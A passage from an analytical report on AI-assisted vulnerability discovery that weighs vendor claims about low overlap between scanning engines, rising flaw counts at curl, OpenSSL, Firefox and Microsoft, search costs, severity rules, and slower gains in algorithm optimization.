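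But AISLE had already searched curl at least twice. It claims five security flaws and 24 other fixes from before the Mythos scan, and 6 of the 18 flaws that curl announced in June. Unless the August flaws were in new code, AISLE's earlier searches had missed them too. Another Mythos run might also have found some of them. Fort doesn't give the cost or number of runs for either side, so the score could partly reflect how long each side searched.

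Mythos found no flaws in August, which meant only that one setup had stopped finding them. In the November scan, Anthropic's own service found five more, all of low severity. Some of the five may be recent mistakes, since the project makes about 11 changes a day, and Stenberg doesn't know which model the service uses.

### AISLE's claim about overlap

Vlcek, who writes for AISLE, claims that the findings of different engines "barely overlap" when they search the same code. If so, a buyer should pay for several engines, and two teams with different engines would rarely waste money on the same flaw. Vlcek gives no counts, and his company benefits if buyers believe him. He adds that one security team's own tool found flaws that every vendor had missed, but also missed some that the vendors found.

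The claim is compatible with the large number of duplicate reports sent to the Linux kernel. Vlcek also argues that everyone who gives a simple prompt to the same public model will get the same findings, and that specialized systems find different ones. The claim fits less well with PROBE, where the other models found most of what Luna reliably found and little of what Luna missed. But PROBE compared models, and a commercial engine may differ from its competitors in much more than the model.

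The curl scans can't test the claim because the maintainers fixed most of what one tool found before the next one started. The tools' findings would have overlapped little even if each tool could have found the same flaws in the original code.

Even on identical code, a low overlap can be misleading. Two Luna runs in PROBE shared only 57% of their findings, so two engines that share half of theirs may differ only slightly more than two runs of the same engine. False reports also lower the overlap. Suppose two engines each make 100 reports, of which 50 are valid, and the only reports they share are 40 valid ones. They share 40% of their reports but 80% of their valid findings.

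A proper test would run each engine several times on the same frozen code with the same budget, and compare only the valid findings. If two engines shared clearly fewer of these than two runs of the same engine did, buying both would be worthwhile. The test should also break down the results by severity, because Vlcek's economic argument depends on the few most valuable flaws, where the overlap could be different.

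### Rising totals and unknown spending

METR's survey of public discoveries counts each flaw once, however many teams found it, so it is closer to the social total than any team's own count is. It shows jumps at curl (from 9 to 36) and OpenSSL (from 6 to 39). Firefox went from 210 published flaws in 2025 to 342 by early August 2026. Microsoft went from 1,243 to 1,927 by 11 August, with flaws published at about 2.5 times the 2025 rate.

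AI accounts for some of the increase. Of the 39 OpenSSL flaws, METR could confirm that AI had found 18, and another 9 came from people or companies that work with AI. Only 26 of Microsoft's 1,927 flaws show any sign of AI use. These are minimum figures, because many researchers may not mention the tools they used.

Without spending figures, these totals are compatible with very different returns. At the pace of early 2026, curl would publish about 75 flaws in a year, eight times as many as in 2025. If spending on curl also rose eightfold, returns would be constant, but if it rose a hundredfold, the elasticity would be only about 0.46 (arithmetic). Allowing for better models would lower both estimates. METR notes that Anthropic promised up to $100 million in Mythos credits for finding and fixing flaws, but doesn't say how much of this paid for searches of any particular program.

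Companies could publish enough data to calculate the returns on AI searches. Pesoli and colleagues want reports of these searches to include the number of runs, the cost of failed runs, and the number of findings before and after removing duplicates. Their example is Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, which took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced "several dozen" findings. The run that found the best-known flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each finding cost at most $417 to $833 on average. Without a record of when each finding first appeared and which ones were repeats, nobody can calculate how many new findings the last hundred runs added.

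The rise at curl included both minor and more serious flaws. Low-severity flaws roughly tripled, from 7 to 22, while more serious ones rose from 2 to 14. Flaws marked as AI finds were more often minor, with 12 of 15 rated low, compared with 10 of the other 21.

These ratings depend on rules that maintainers can change. In the autumn, curl raised its standard for calling something a low-severity flaw, so more of the unlikely problems now count as ordinary bugs. The team classed 36 of the 45 claims from OSS-Scanner this way. Stenberg says the share of confirmed flaws was below this year's average, but the stricter rule may account for part of the difference. If curl had rejected half of its 22 low-severity flaws from early 2026, its total for that period would have been 25 flaws instead of 36. A later fall in the count could therefore come from the new rule even if searches were as productive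 as before.

Dates also depend on disclosure policy. The curl team publishes flaws with each new version, and Microsoft's dates show when it released a fix, which may be long after the discovery. In November, Stenberg put the year's confirmed curl flaws at 81. METR's count, plus the ten from the September release and the 24 that Stenberg announced in October, comes to only 70. Most of the remaining 11 were probably awaiting the next release. A month without reports, or an early release to fix one serious flaw, can change the curve even if people keep finding flaws at the same rate.

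The security company VulnCheck, which METR cites, counted 10% more flaws that attackers are known to have used in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number of all published flaws rose by 45%. The additional flaws may be less useful to attackers, or maintainers may fix them in time. Attackers may also have easier ways in, such as stolen passwords. But attackers often start using a flaw months or years after it is published, so the gap may still close.

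METR found no clear acceleration in algorithm optimization. The chess program Stockfish still gains about 50 points a year on the Elo scale of playing strength, and its developers have credited a language model in only one accepted change, a 0.6% speed-up. Gurobi, a commercial program for solving planning problems, became 13.1% faster in its 2024 release and 0.6% faster in 2025. METR finds this puzzling because one research team reported beating the best known result on all five optimization problems it tried, using very little computing power.

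Lower spending, tasks that suit current models less well, or secrecy could explain the difference from security. A company that reports a flaw in someone else's software usually needs the maintainers to publish a fix, but a company that makes its own training code faster can profit without telling anyone. OpenAI has said that its own model helped make text generation more than 15% more efficient, a gain that does not appear in any of METR's public series. Other laboratories may be paying to discover the same improvement.
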